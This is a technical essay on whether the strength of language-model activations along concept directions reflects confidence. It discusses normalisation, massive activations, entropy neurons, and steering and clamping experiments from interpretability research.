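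The rise in entropy probably doesn't reflect growing doubt. The prompt contains the whole grid with coordinates and specifies whether the agent has the key, so a model that reads it correctly has no reason to be unsure of its position. The probes also became less accurate, identifying the exact position in 35% of held-out states before reasoning and 13% after it. By the end of its reasoning, the model may represent its position less clearly in the activations that the probes read, because it has already chosen a move.

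Two other measures moved in the opposite direction. In a separate set of runs, the probability of the move the model eventually chose rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of its reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The model also reported less uncertainty about its situation when asked directly near the point where its choice settled. The spread of the probes' probabilities therefore seems to measure how hard the state was to decode rather than how unsure the model was about it.

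## The length of the whole activation vector

A reading along one direction can rise simply because the whole activation vector has become longer. For a direction **d** of length one, activation strength is the length of the vector, ‖**x**‖, multiplied by the cosine of the angle θ between the two:

**d** · **x** = ‖**x**‖ cos θ

The cosine is 1 if the vector points exactly along the direction and 0 if the two are at right angles. The table uses the heat direction (0.6, 0.8) from the first toy example.

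| Token | Activation vector | Length | Cosine with heat | Strength for heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 0.89 | 2 |
| B | (6, 3) | 6.71 | 0.89 | 6 |
| C | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Tokens A and B have the same cosine, but B's vector is three times as long, so heat and every other concept are three times as strong in B as in A. If the model were more confident only about heat, its vector would normally turn towards heat as well as get longer.

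### Layer normalisation

In most current language models, each block (an attention or feed-forward component) reads a rescaled copy of the activation vector and adds its output to the original. The classic method of rescaling, LayerNorm, has four steps:

1. Subtract the average of the entries from each entry.
2. Divide by the standard deviation of the entries.
3. Multiply each entry by its own learned number, called a gain.
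4. Add a learned offset to each entry.

For example, (2, 4, 6, 8) has an average of 5, and subtracting it leaves (−3, −1, 1, 3). Dividing by the standard deviation of about 2.24 gives (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). The vector (20, 40, 60, 80) gives the same result.

Llama models use RMSNorm, which skips the first and last steps and divides by the root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry. This equals the vector's length divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of entries. Before the gains, the strength of the rescaled vector is therefore √*n* × cos θ. Tokens A and B both get √2 × 0.89 ≈ 1.26, and the block can't tell them apart. (Keeping only the signs of the entries also gives every vector the same length.)

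The cosine also depends on more than the concept being measured. Suppose the text at token C also expresses anger, which adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to the heat direction. The raw strength for heat is still 2, but the length rises from 2 to 4.47 and the cosine falls from 1 to 0.45. The heat component of the next block's input therefore falls by more than half. Unlike interference, this happens even when the directions are at right angles.

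*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) notes that very long vectors have a limited direct role in what each block computes, because the blocks work on normalised inputs. Length still affects how far a block can turn the vector. An output of length 5, added at right angles to the vector, turns a vector of length 10 by about 27 degrees but one of length 100 by only about 3 degrees.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models depend on the division. The researchers replaced each vector's own standard deviation with a fixed number in four GPT-2 models, one normalisation step at a time, and retrained the models as they went. On filtered test text, the loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's. Models can therefore learn to work almost as well with raw strengths, although the lengths of their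 vectors also became more uniform.

In unmodified models, ignoring changes in length can cause large errors. Researchers often estimate an attention head's effect on the next-token scores by treating the divisor in the final normalisation as fixed. For GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues found that the average error of these estimates was 49% of the average true effect, because removing a head also changes the vector's length.

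### Growth through the layers

How the vector's length changes with depth depends on where the model applies normalisation. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared three designs by measuring the variance of the vector's entries, which rises with the square of its length.

| Where the model normalises | Example | Growth of variance with depth |
|---|---|---|
| After adding each block's output | The original transformer | Mostly constant |
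| Each block's input | Llama 3 | Exponential |
| Each block's input and output | Gemma 2, OLMo 2 | Roughly linear |

Normalising the outputs limits growth because it limits the length of the vector each block can add. Adding 100 vectors of length 1 gives a total length of 10 if they are all at right angles to each other and 100 if they all point the same way. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the average size of the activation vector's entries grows at most linearly with depth in this design, whereas normalising only the inputs sets no such limit.

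GPT-2 XL normalises only the inputs, and its vectors grow by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold. A heat reading of 2 at layer 5 and one of almost 10 at layer 41 could therefore come from the same cosine. Someone who plotted strength against depth might think the model was becoming more certain about the heat.

### Massive activations

Some tokens have extremely long vectors because a few of their entries are enormous. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call these entries massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In one layer of Llama 2 7B, the largest entry had a size of 2,622, while the median was 0.2. In Mixtral 8x7B, the largest was 7,100 and the median was 0.3. Massive activations always appear in the same few positions in the vector. They occur mostly on tokens with little meaning of their own, such as the first token, full stops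 and line breaks.

The values of the massive activations hardly depend on the text. Across 100 texts, the largest entry in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. When the researchers set the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. When the researchers set each one to its average value instead, accuracy stayed at 69%. A model can therefore depend heavily on a large activation that carries almost no information about its input.

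A massive activation can easily outweigh the rest of the vector in a concept reading. Vectors in Llama 2 7B have 4,096 entries, so a direction of length one typically has entries of about 1/64 in size. An entry of 2,557 then changes the reading by about 40, while the ordinary entries together usually change it by less than 1 along a random direction.

Normalisation shrinks the ordinary entries almost to zero. The two largest entries alone give the vector a root mean square of about 46, so dividing by it reduces an entry of 0.2 to about 0.004. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that normalisation turns tokens with such large entries into nearly constant vectors in Llama and Qwen models. A weak concept reading on one of these tokens is therefore not evidence that the model is uncertain about the concept.

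Newer models have massive activations too. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes values above 65,000 in Gemma 3, too large for a common 16-bit number format. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they appear on the first token across diverse inputs in Qwen3-4B.

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B sequences of five random tokens, and the first token still developed massive activations. They traced the cause to a single entry in the input to an early feed-forward block. When that entry was large enough, massive activations followed, even if the rest of the input was random numbers. They found an entry with a similar effect in all six models they examined, which had up to 32 billion parameters.

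### Entropy neurons

At the last layer, a longer vector can make a model less confident in its output. Each of the thousands of neurons in the final feed-forward block adds a fixed vector multiplied by the neuron's current activation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies a small group of these, called entropy neurons. They add long vectors that barely change any token's score directly, because the vectors are nearly perpendicular to the token vectors that make up the output matrix. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions have almost no direct effect on the scores, and the vectors that entropy neurons add lie almost entirely in those dimensions.

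Entropy neurons affect the output through the final normalisation. Suppose a vector of length 3 gives "hot" log-odds of 2 against "cold". An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, in a direction that the output matrix maps to zero. The total length becomes √(3² + 4²) = 5, so after normalisation the original part is 3/5 as large as before. The log-odds fall to 1.2, and the probability of "hot" rather than "cold" falls from 88% to 77%.

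"Hot" is still the more probable word, and the raw strength along the hot-versus-cold direction has not changed. Someone who measured that strength before the final normalisation would miss the change in confidence.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated the test with the divisor in the final normalisation frozen. Freezing it made no significant difference for random neurons but greatly reduced the effect of entropy neurons. The normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma models.

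The researchers also gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact repeat. The model was much more confident during the repeat. Limiting one entropy neuron to its average activation from the first pass lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. On ordinary text, this neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

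In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found sparse autoencoder features for the same kind of direction in Gemma 2 2B. The combined activation of two features with opposite directions correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's output. Removing their direction lowered the entropy, but much less when the researchers froze the divisor. Here, a feature's activation strength does track the model's uncertainty about the next token, though not about a concept in the text.

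*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions using a supplied document. In three models, setting 30 entropy neurons to their average activations lowered the entropy of the answers, while doing the same to 50 random neurons had almost no effect. Attention heads that copy text from the document made correct answers more probable but also activated the entropy neurons. The researchers argue that this can make a correct answer look uncertain.

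Baroni and colleagues tested the mechanism by removing normalisation from GPT-2 Medium. After that, fixing its three strongest entropy neurons at their average activations no longer changed the loss. The modified model was also overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. The researchers suspect other causes as well because the increase in overconfidence was so large.

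Entropy neurons can also change a model's answer. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement followed by the beginning of the same statement, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5 continued with "English", but switched to "Japanese" when the researchers fixed its entropy neurons at their average values. Such switches were rare. Of the prompts where the model first gave neither the true nor the false answer, 2.5% switched to the false one, compared with 0.3% when the researchers fixed random neurons instead.

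*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds that base models and their post-trained versions, such as chat models, differ in confidence but have mostly the same entropy neurons, so the difference must have another cause. A monitor would gain little from reading the directions that the output matrix barely uses. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), that part of the final vector predicts whether an answer is correct, but adds almost nothing to what the rest of the vector predicts.

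### Length and familiarity in image recognition

The best evidence linking longer vectors to greater certainty comes from image recognition. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) uses vector length to detect images unlike those in the training data, because these images often produce shorter vectors.

Training helps to explain why. A classifier's scores for the possible classes also form a vector, and its length affects the classifier's confidence but not which class ranks first. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 67%, and doubling them raises it to 87%. As with a probe that separates its examples perfectly, larger scores keep reducing the loss on images the network already classifies correctly, so training keeps lengthening the score vectors.

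*Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) identifies this as a cause of overconfidence and divides the scores by their length during training. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) divides them after training instead, which amounts to temperature scaling with a different temperature for each image. Dividing by the length would make little sense if it were a reliable measure of confidence.

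As with capsules, researchers can train a network to give length a particular meaning. *MagFace* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduces a training loss that makes a face's vector longer the more easily the network can recognise the person, so the length measures the quality of the photograph.

Without such training, length can be misleading. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) examines a detector that measures how far an image's vector lies from those of familiar classes. When the researchers shortened the vectors of unfamiliar images to about half their length, the detector classified all of the images as familiar, although the vectors' directions had not changed. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) points out that a perfect picture of a cat can also seem unfamiliar because its vector is unusually long. In both studies, dividing the vectors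 by their length improved detection.

Even where length does track familiarity or image quality, it applies to the whole image. Suppose a sharp photograph gives strengths of 6 for "dog" and 4 for "grass", and fog halves the vector's length without changing its direction, so the strengths fall to 3 and 2. The network may be less sure about the whole scene, but the lower strength for "dog" doesn't show particular doubt about the dog. If the animal might be a wolf but the grass is clearly visible, a measure of confidence should fall for "dog" and stay the same for "grass", but a change in length alone scales both strengths by the same factor.

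### Choosing a normalisation

How researchers should handle length depends on what they are comparing. They should always check for massive activations first, and they should usually leave out the first token.

| Comparison | Suitable measure | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a concept's direction the vector contains, on tokens at one layer | Raw dot product | Differences in length affect every concept |
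| What the next block reads on two tokens | Dot product after that block's own normalisation, including the gains | Other active concepts change the divisor |
| One concept at two layers | Standard deviations above the average for that layer, using the same texts | The concept's direction may differ between layers |
| A middle layer and the output tokens | Final normalisation, then the token vectors | Later layers may still transform the vector |
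| Two different models | Rank among the same texts, or calibrated probability | Neither shows what the strength represents |

Readings from different layers can be compared by how many standard deviations they are from their layer's average. Suppose heat readings average 1 at layer 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 5 at layer 41, with a standard deviation of 2.5. A reading of 2 at layer 5 and one of 10 at layer 41 are then both two standard deviations above average. To compare middle-layer vectors with output tokens, *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) applies the model's final RMSNorm to the vectors so that their scale suits the output matrix.

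Reporting the cosine alongside the raw strength helps show whether length explains a difference between two sentences. If the heat feature is twice as strong in "the soup is scalding" as in "the soup may be scalding" but the cosine is the same, the difference comes from the vector's length and isn't specific to heat. If the raw strength is the same but the cosine is lower for "may be scalding", something other than heat has made that sentence's vector longer, perhaps a direction that represents doubt.

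## What happens when activation strength is changed

Researchers can test whether a model uses activation strength as a degree of belief by changing the strength while the model runs and keeping the text the same. This is a more direct test than measuring activations on ordinary texts, which can't settle the question because other things change from one text to the next. If strength along a concept's direction is the model's confidence that the concept applies, raising the strength should make the model more confident that it does. That added confidence should combine with the evidence in the text according to Bayes' rule and leave unrelated beliefs unchanged.

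### Steering as a change in the prior

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* gives the most detailed argument for this view. In it, Eric Bigelow, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues compare steering a model with showing it examples. They asked models "Is the following statement something you would say?" about statements that fit or didn't fit a persona, such as someone interested in science or music. For half of the statements, the answer that fitted the persona was "No", so a model couldn't match the persona just by agreeing more often. Each prompt began with up to 128 questions answered in character, and the researchers measured the probability that the model's next answer would also be in character.

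Under Bayes' rule, the posterior log-odds that the persona applies are the prior log-odds plus the evidence from the examples. An ideal observer would count every example equally. Language models learn less from each additional example, so Bigelow and colleagues made the evidence grow with N^(1−α) instead of N, where N is the number of examples and α is between 0 and 1. For steering, they took a difference of means at one layer and added *m* times that direction to the activations. They assumed that a logistic classifier could read the model's belief from the activations, in which case each unit of steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Since this amount doesn't depend on the examples, they treat it as a change in the prior. The full formula is

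log-odds of the persona = *b* + *am* + γN^(1−α)

where *b* is the prior log-odds without steering, *a* is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ is the weight of the examples.

The researchers also had the model label financial sentences as positive, neutral or negative, but gave it examples with swapped labels. Suppose that for this task *b* = −4, *a* = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the evidence is the square root of the number of examples.

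| Examples | Evidence | Log-odds of swapped labels, no steering | Log-odds with *m* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 (2%) | −2 (12%) |
| 4 | 2 | −2 (12%) | 0 (50%) |
| 16 | 4 | 0 (50%) | 2 (88%) |
| 64 | 8 | 4 (98%) | 6 (99.8%) |

Steering adds 2 to the log-odds in every row, but raises the probability by 10 percentage points in the first row, 38 in the second and third, and less than 2 in the last. It also cuts the number of examples needed for a 50% chance from 16 to 4. Steering in the opposite direction, with *m* = −1, would raise that number to 36.

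Real models behaved much like this within a limited range of steering. The probability of answering in character followed an S-shaped curve as the researchers increased either the steering or N^(1−α). For each persona, they fitted the four parameters to 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering magnitudes. They then left out a few neighbouring magnitudes at a time and predicted the probabilities at those magnitudes from the remaining data. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98, averaged over five personas that the model rarely adopted without examples.

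The correlation was also 0.97 or 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B. It was 0.96 for the swapped labels and 0.87 for personas the model already tended to match, including those with interests in science or music. The formula is therefore a good summary of how examples and steering combine. But most of the magnitudes the researchers left out of the fitting lay between ones they had included, so any smooth curve of roughly the right shape would have predicted them fairly well.

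### A firmer belief or a stronger disposition

The experiments measure only the model's answers, and a stronger disposition could produce the same answers as a firmer belief. Steering might make a model more inclined to answer like a music lover without changing what it takes to be true of itself or the conversation. If steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the in-character answer, the softmax turns this into an S-shaped curve and the effect adds to that of the examples, whether steering changes the model's beliefs or only its disposition.

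The formula can't show that steering changes the prior, either. In the worked example, one unit of steering has the same effect as the first four examples, so it could equally well represent imaginary evidence. Bayes' rule adds the prior and evidence terms, so a constant in the sum could belong to either.

Questions about the examples could help distinguish a firmer belief that the labels are swapped from a stronger disposition to swap them, because a belief affects more than the behaviour used to measure it. After showing a model examples with swapped labels and steering it, an experimenter could ask which labelling scheme the examples follow, or how the person who wrote them would label the next sentence. A firmer belief should change these answers too, whereas a stronger disposition might change only the model's own labels. Asking the model how sure it is would be less informative, because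 steering can also change stated confidence directly, as it did in Gemma 3 27B.

Steering results also don't directly show how natural strength behaves. If examples and steering act on the same quantity, examples should raise the natural reading along the steering direction by a predictable amount. In the worked example, the reading should exceed its no-example level by one unit after 4 examples, two after 16, and four after 64. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to the probabilities of answers rather than to such readings, so the fit does not test this prediction.

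One of their exploratory results gives some reason to doubt that the two match. They recalculated the steering direction from prompts that already contained examples, and its similarity to the original direction dropped suddenly after the first example. Steering along the new directions, scaled to the original's length, had a weaker effect. The difference between answering in and out of character therefore depends on the context, so examples may not move the activations along the original steering direction.

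Steering also worked in only one or a few layers of each model, and had no clear effect in phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The researchers suggest that such models may represent belief nonlinearly, or that their method didn't find a good direction. Either explanation could be right, but both make the theory hard to refute, because any failure to steer can be explained as a failure to find the belief.

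### The same curve without beliefs

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived an S-shaped curve without assuming that the model has beliefs about concepts. Their simplified network has learned the exact probability of each next token in its training data, and each concept is a set of tokens. Steering along a difference of means then multiplies each token's probability by e^(*mM*) and rescales the results to sum to one. *M* is how much higher the token's log-probability is, on average, in texts with the concept than in texts without it.

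Suppose a model can call a soup "cold", "warm" or "scalding", and that *M* for the heat direction is 0, 2 and 3 respectively.

| Steering *m* | "cold" | "warm" | "scalding" | "warm" or "scalding" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 58% | 8% | 67% |
| 2 | 5% | 68% | 27% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 48% | 51% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 11% | 89% | over 99.99% |

The combined probability of the two heat words follows an S-shaped curve, while the probability of "warm" rises and then falls. By *m* = 3, the model is almost certain to choose a heat word, and further steering mainly replaces "warm" with "scalding". That looks more like a change in the degree of heat than a change in confidence, though tracking only "warm" would suggest that strong steering had made the model less confident about the heat.

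Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that most tokens in their simplified network rise and fall in this way, while those with the highest *M* keep rising. They then tested eleven language models on 12 concepts, such as joy and mathematics. At each steering strength, they generated 32 responses to each of 12 prompts and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The share of responses with the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In some cases it didn't, because the steering made punctuation marks the most likely tokens and the text broke down.

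An S-shaped response to steering is weak evidence that activation strength represents concept confidence. The softmax produces this shape whenever steering shifts the output's log-odds steadily, whatever the reason for the shift. The derivation does support a link with output confidence, since *M* is a difference between the log-probabilities of tokens.

It also shows that steering makes the simplified network's predictions worse on average. For small amounts of steering, the loss rises with the square of *m*, so doubling the steering quadruples the increase in loss. Changing beliefs that were already correct would be expected to have this effect, but so would any other change to a network with perfect predictions. The language models showed the same pattern near *m* = 0.

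### Doses and ceilings

An S-shaped curve makes the effect of steering hard to summarise in one number. In the swapped-label example, a unit of steering appears to have a large effect after 4 examples and almost none after 64, though it adds the same amount to the log-odds each time. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) finds that the responses it measured were not proportional to the amount of steering. It therefore argues against comparing slopes, since a slope depends on the amount of steering and is uninformative when the response is near its ceiling. The alternative is to compare the amounts of steering needed to produce the same response.

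Some methods provide almost no gradual control. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), increasing a scaling factor changed the model's internal representations abruptly, and further increases had little effect. Applying the change to more layers had a smoother effect. If the scaling factor represented a degree of belief, it would be odd for the response to depend so much on which setting the researcher adjusted.

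When a steering vector is large enough, the final normalisation leaves almost no trace of anything else in the activation vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output then depends only on the steering vector and not on the prompt. At that point steering no longer resembles a change of belief, because someone who became completely certain that a conversation was joyful would still know what language it was in and what the last question had been.

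The persona experiments show a related breakdown. With strong enough steering, the probability of an answer in character approached 50%, even after many examples. It should have approached 100% if steering only made the belief firmer. Loss of the prompt would explain the 50% figure exactly. A model that says "Yes" to every statement with the same probability, say 90%, is in character 90% of the time when "Yes" is right and 10% of the time when "No" is right, which averages to 50%.

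Moderate steering can also unintentionally affect other beliefs. Sarfati and colleagues found that steering Llama in a straight line across a belief manifold made its predictions too widely spread.

### Clamping a feature

Researchers can also clamp an SAE feature, which means holding its activation at a chosen value regardless of the text. Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times the highest activation they had observed, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping the transit infrastructure feature to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise wouldn't have.

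If the bridge feature measured confidence that the text refers to the bridge, raising it should make the model surer of that reference. It's not clear why this should change what the model says it is. The activation is also set far above any natural value. Suppose the highest natural activation corresponds to log-odds of 5, or a probability of 99.3%. Ten times that activation gives log-odds of 50, which raises the probability by less than one percentage point but makes the vector added to the activations ten times as long. Greater certainty about the bridge could hardly explain behaviour that appears only at the higher value.

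Other clamping results look much more like changes of belief. One feature activates on mistakes in code, such as a misspelled variable name or a division by zero. When the researchers clamped it to a high value on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault. Another feature activates on functions that add numbers, and clamping it on made the model treat other code as addition.

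In these cases, the model acted as if something false about the code were true and made predictions that followed from it. This is better evidence that the feature represents something about the code itself than a tendency to mention a topic would be. But a feature that marked code as faulty without representing how certain the model was would have the same effects. Setting a feature to extreme values can show what it represents, but testing whether its strength represents confidence requires intermediate values and code where it is unclear whether there is a fault.

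### Plateaus

Small changes in activation sometimes have almost no effect. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activation vectors after the first layer for the last token of two prompts. They moved from one vector to the other in 50 steps and measured how far the vector at the last layer moved from its original position.

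One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". For most of the way between the two prompts, the output stayed close to that of one or the other, with a sharp jump in between. For two similar prompts, which ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly steady rate. In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while the output of networks with random weights changed at a nearly steady rate.

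In the pairs of dissimilar prompts that Janiak and colleagues examined closely, the difference between the scores of the two likely next tokens stayed flat and then jumped. This difference is the log-odds between the tokens, so the log-odds changed unevenly. A plateau in probability alone would not show this, because probability flattens near 0 and 1 even when log-odds change steadily.

Plateaus would help a network tolerate interference. If it processes a slightly distorted "very" as "very", it can keep small errors from growing in later layers. On this interpretation, a weak activation could be a real signal in the vector and still have no influence, because later layers remove it. A monitor that read it as a 10% suspicion would be measuring something that doesn't affect the model's behavior.

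The experiment changed whole vectors in an early layer, not the strength of one concept, so it doesn't show that particular features have thresholds. The jumps were smoother when the researchers made the change in the seventh layer of one model instead. They report that Gemma models were an exception, which matters because many studies of SAE features use Gemma.

Averaging could have hidden plateaus in the persona experiments. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over 100 sequences of examples. If the model switched abruptly from one answer to the other on each prompt, but at a different amount of steering for each, the average would still rise smoothly. Researchers would have to plot the response to each prompt separately to find out whether the model's belief changes gradually.

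### Strong activations with weak effects

Templeton and colleagues estimated each feature's influence on an output by multiplying its activation by the output's sensitivity to that feature, a method called attribution. They also measured this influence directly by setting each feature to zero. One prompt they gave Claude 3 Sonnet was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". To complete it correctly, the model has to combine the facts that Bryant played in Los Angeles, that Los Angeles is in California, and that the capital of California is Sacramento.

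Features for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers (Bryant's team) had the largest effects on the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". But the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active across the prompt, and the California feature was the 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects, compared with eight of the ten features ranked highest by attribution.

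A feature that is active on only a few tokens has a low average across the prompt, and different features may have different scales, so a low average doesn't mean that the model doubted whether California was relevant. The ranking also depends on the question. When the prompt asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the features for California and Los Angeles had little effect. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and they found less interesting features when they used the same method on some other prompts.

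Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared features with equally large activations in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose features that pointed towards a clear group of output tokens and paired each with one that was active at the same position and had a matching norm, but had no clear link to any tokens. Removing a chosen feature changed the score of its most closely associated token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing its partner changed the same score by 0.02 to 0.13.

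A change of 0.8 raises or lowers the token's odds against an unaffected token by a factor of about 2.2, and a change of 7.1 by a factor of about 1,200. For the partner features, the factor is at most 1.14. The comparison favours the first kind of feature because it covers only the token that this feature was known to affect, and the partners could have had large effects on other tokens. Still, it shows that the same amount of activation can have a large effect on a particular prediction or almost none.

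A feature with a clear meaning doesn't necessarily have a large effect either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three language models. They scored each autoencoder on how well a language model could explain its features and how well those features worked for steering. The rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.30, so if one picked two of the autoencoders at random, the more interpretable one would be better for steering about 65% of the time.

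To find features that steer the model well, the researchers amplified one feature at a time and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Many features barely changed them. Selecting those that caused the largest changes raised the average steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, from 0.13 to 0.33 for Gemma 2 2B, from 0.17 to 0.40 for Qwen 2.5 3B and from 0.14 to 0.29 for Gemma 2 9B. An autoencoder's gain from this selection was almost unrelated to its interpretability.

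Wang and colleagues measure "Δ Token Confidence", the change in the average of −log *p* over the most probable tokens, and interpret a decrease as greater confidence. That interpretation can be wrong when the average includes more than one token. If two tokens have probabilities of 50% each, the average is 0.69. If they have 90% and 10%, the model is clearly more confident, but the average rises to 1.20. The size of the change is still reasonable evidence that a feature affects the output. But even if the direction of the change were right, it would measure the model's confidence in its output, not in the feature's concept.

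### One feature with many effects

Removing the same feature can also affect the output differently in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, introduced Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to study this. They removed one active feature at a time from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, in up to 64 contexts for each feature, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Removing a feature always causes a change along the same direction at that layer, but later layers transform the change, so they tested whether the final effects still share a direction.

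Researchers changed the activation strength of features that help represent which country a city is in, taken from three types of autoencoder. Of the 10,632 features with enough data, only 25 shifted the token scores in one consistent direction. Depending on the autoencoder, between 14% and 36% had effects that varied within a few dimensions, and most of the others had no clear pattern.

Features involved in following patterns in the prompt were even less consistent. One task required the model to find trigger words in a list and give the label that the prompt had assigned to them. Removing nine such features from one autoencoder lowered accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others with similar average strength and frequency of activation left accuracy at about 94%. The first nine mattered a great deal, but the words they made more likely depended on the prompt. For example, a feature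 that helps a model copy a word has to make "apple" more likely in one text and "car" more likely in another.

These results are evidence against the idea that a feature has a fixed effect on the output, but they are weaker evidence against reading its strength as confidence, because a belief also has different effects in different contexts. Greater certainty that a soup is hot should favour "cool" after "let it" and "yes" after "Is it hot?". In the persona task, a firmer belief should favour "Yes" for some statements and "No" for others. Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis would record these as opposite effects, even if the belief had changed by the same amount each time.

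A test of confidence should therefore check whether the effects in each context match those of a change of belief, not whether they are all in the same direction. It would also need to vary the strength in small steps within its natural range. Hoang and colleagues removed each feature completely, so their experiment can't show whether halving its activation would halve a log-odds, make the soup less hot, or have no effect unless the strength crossed a threshold.
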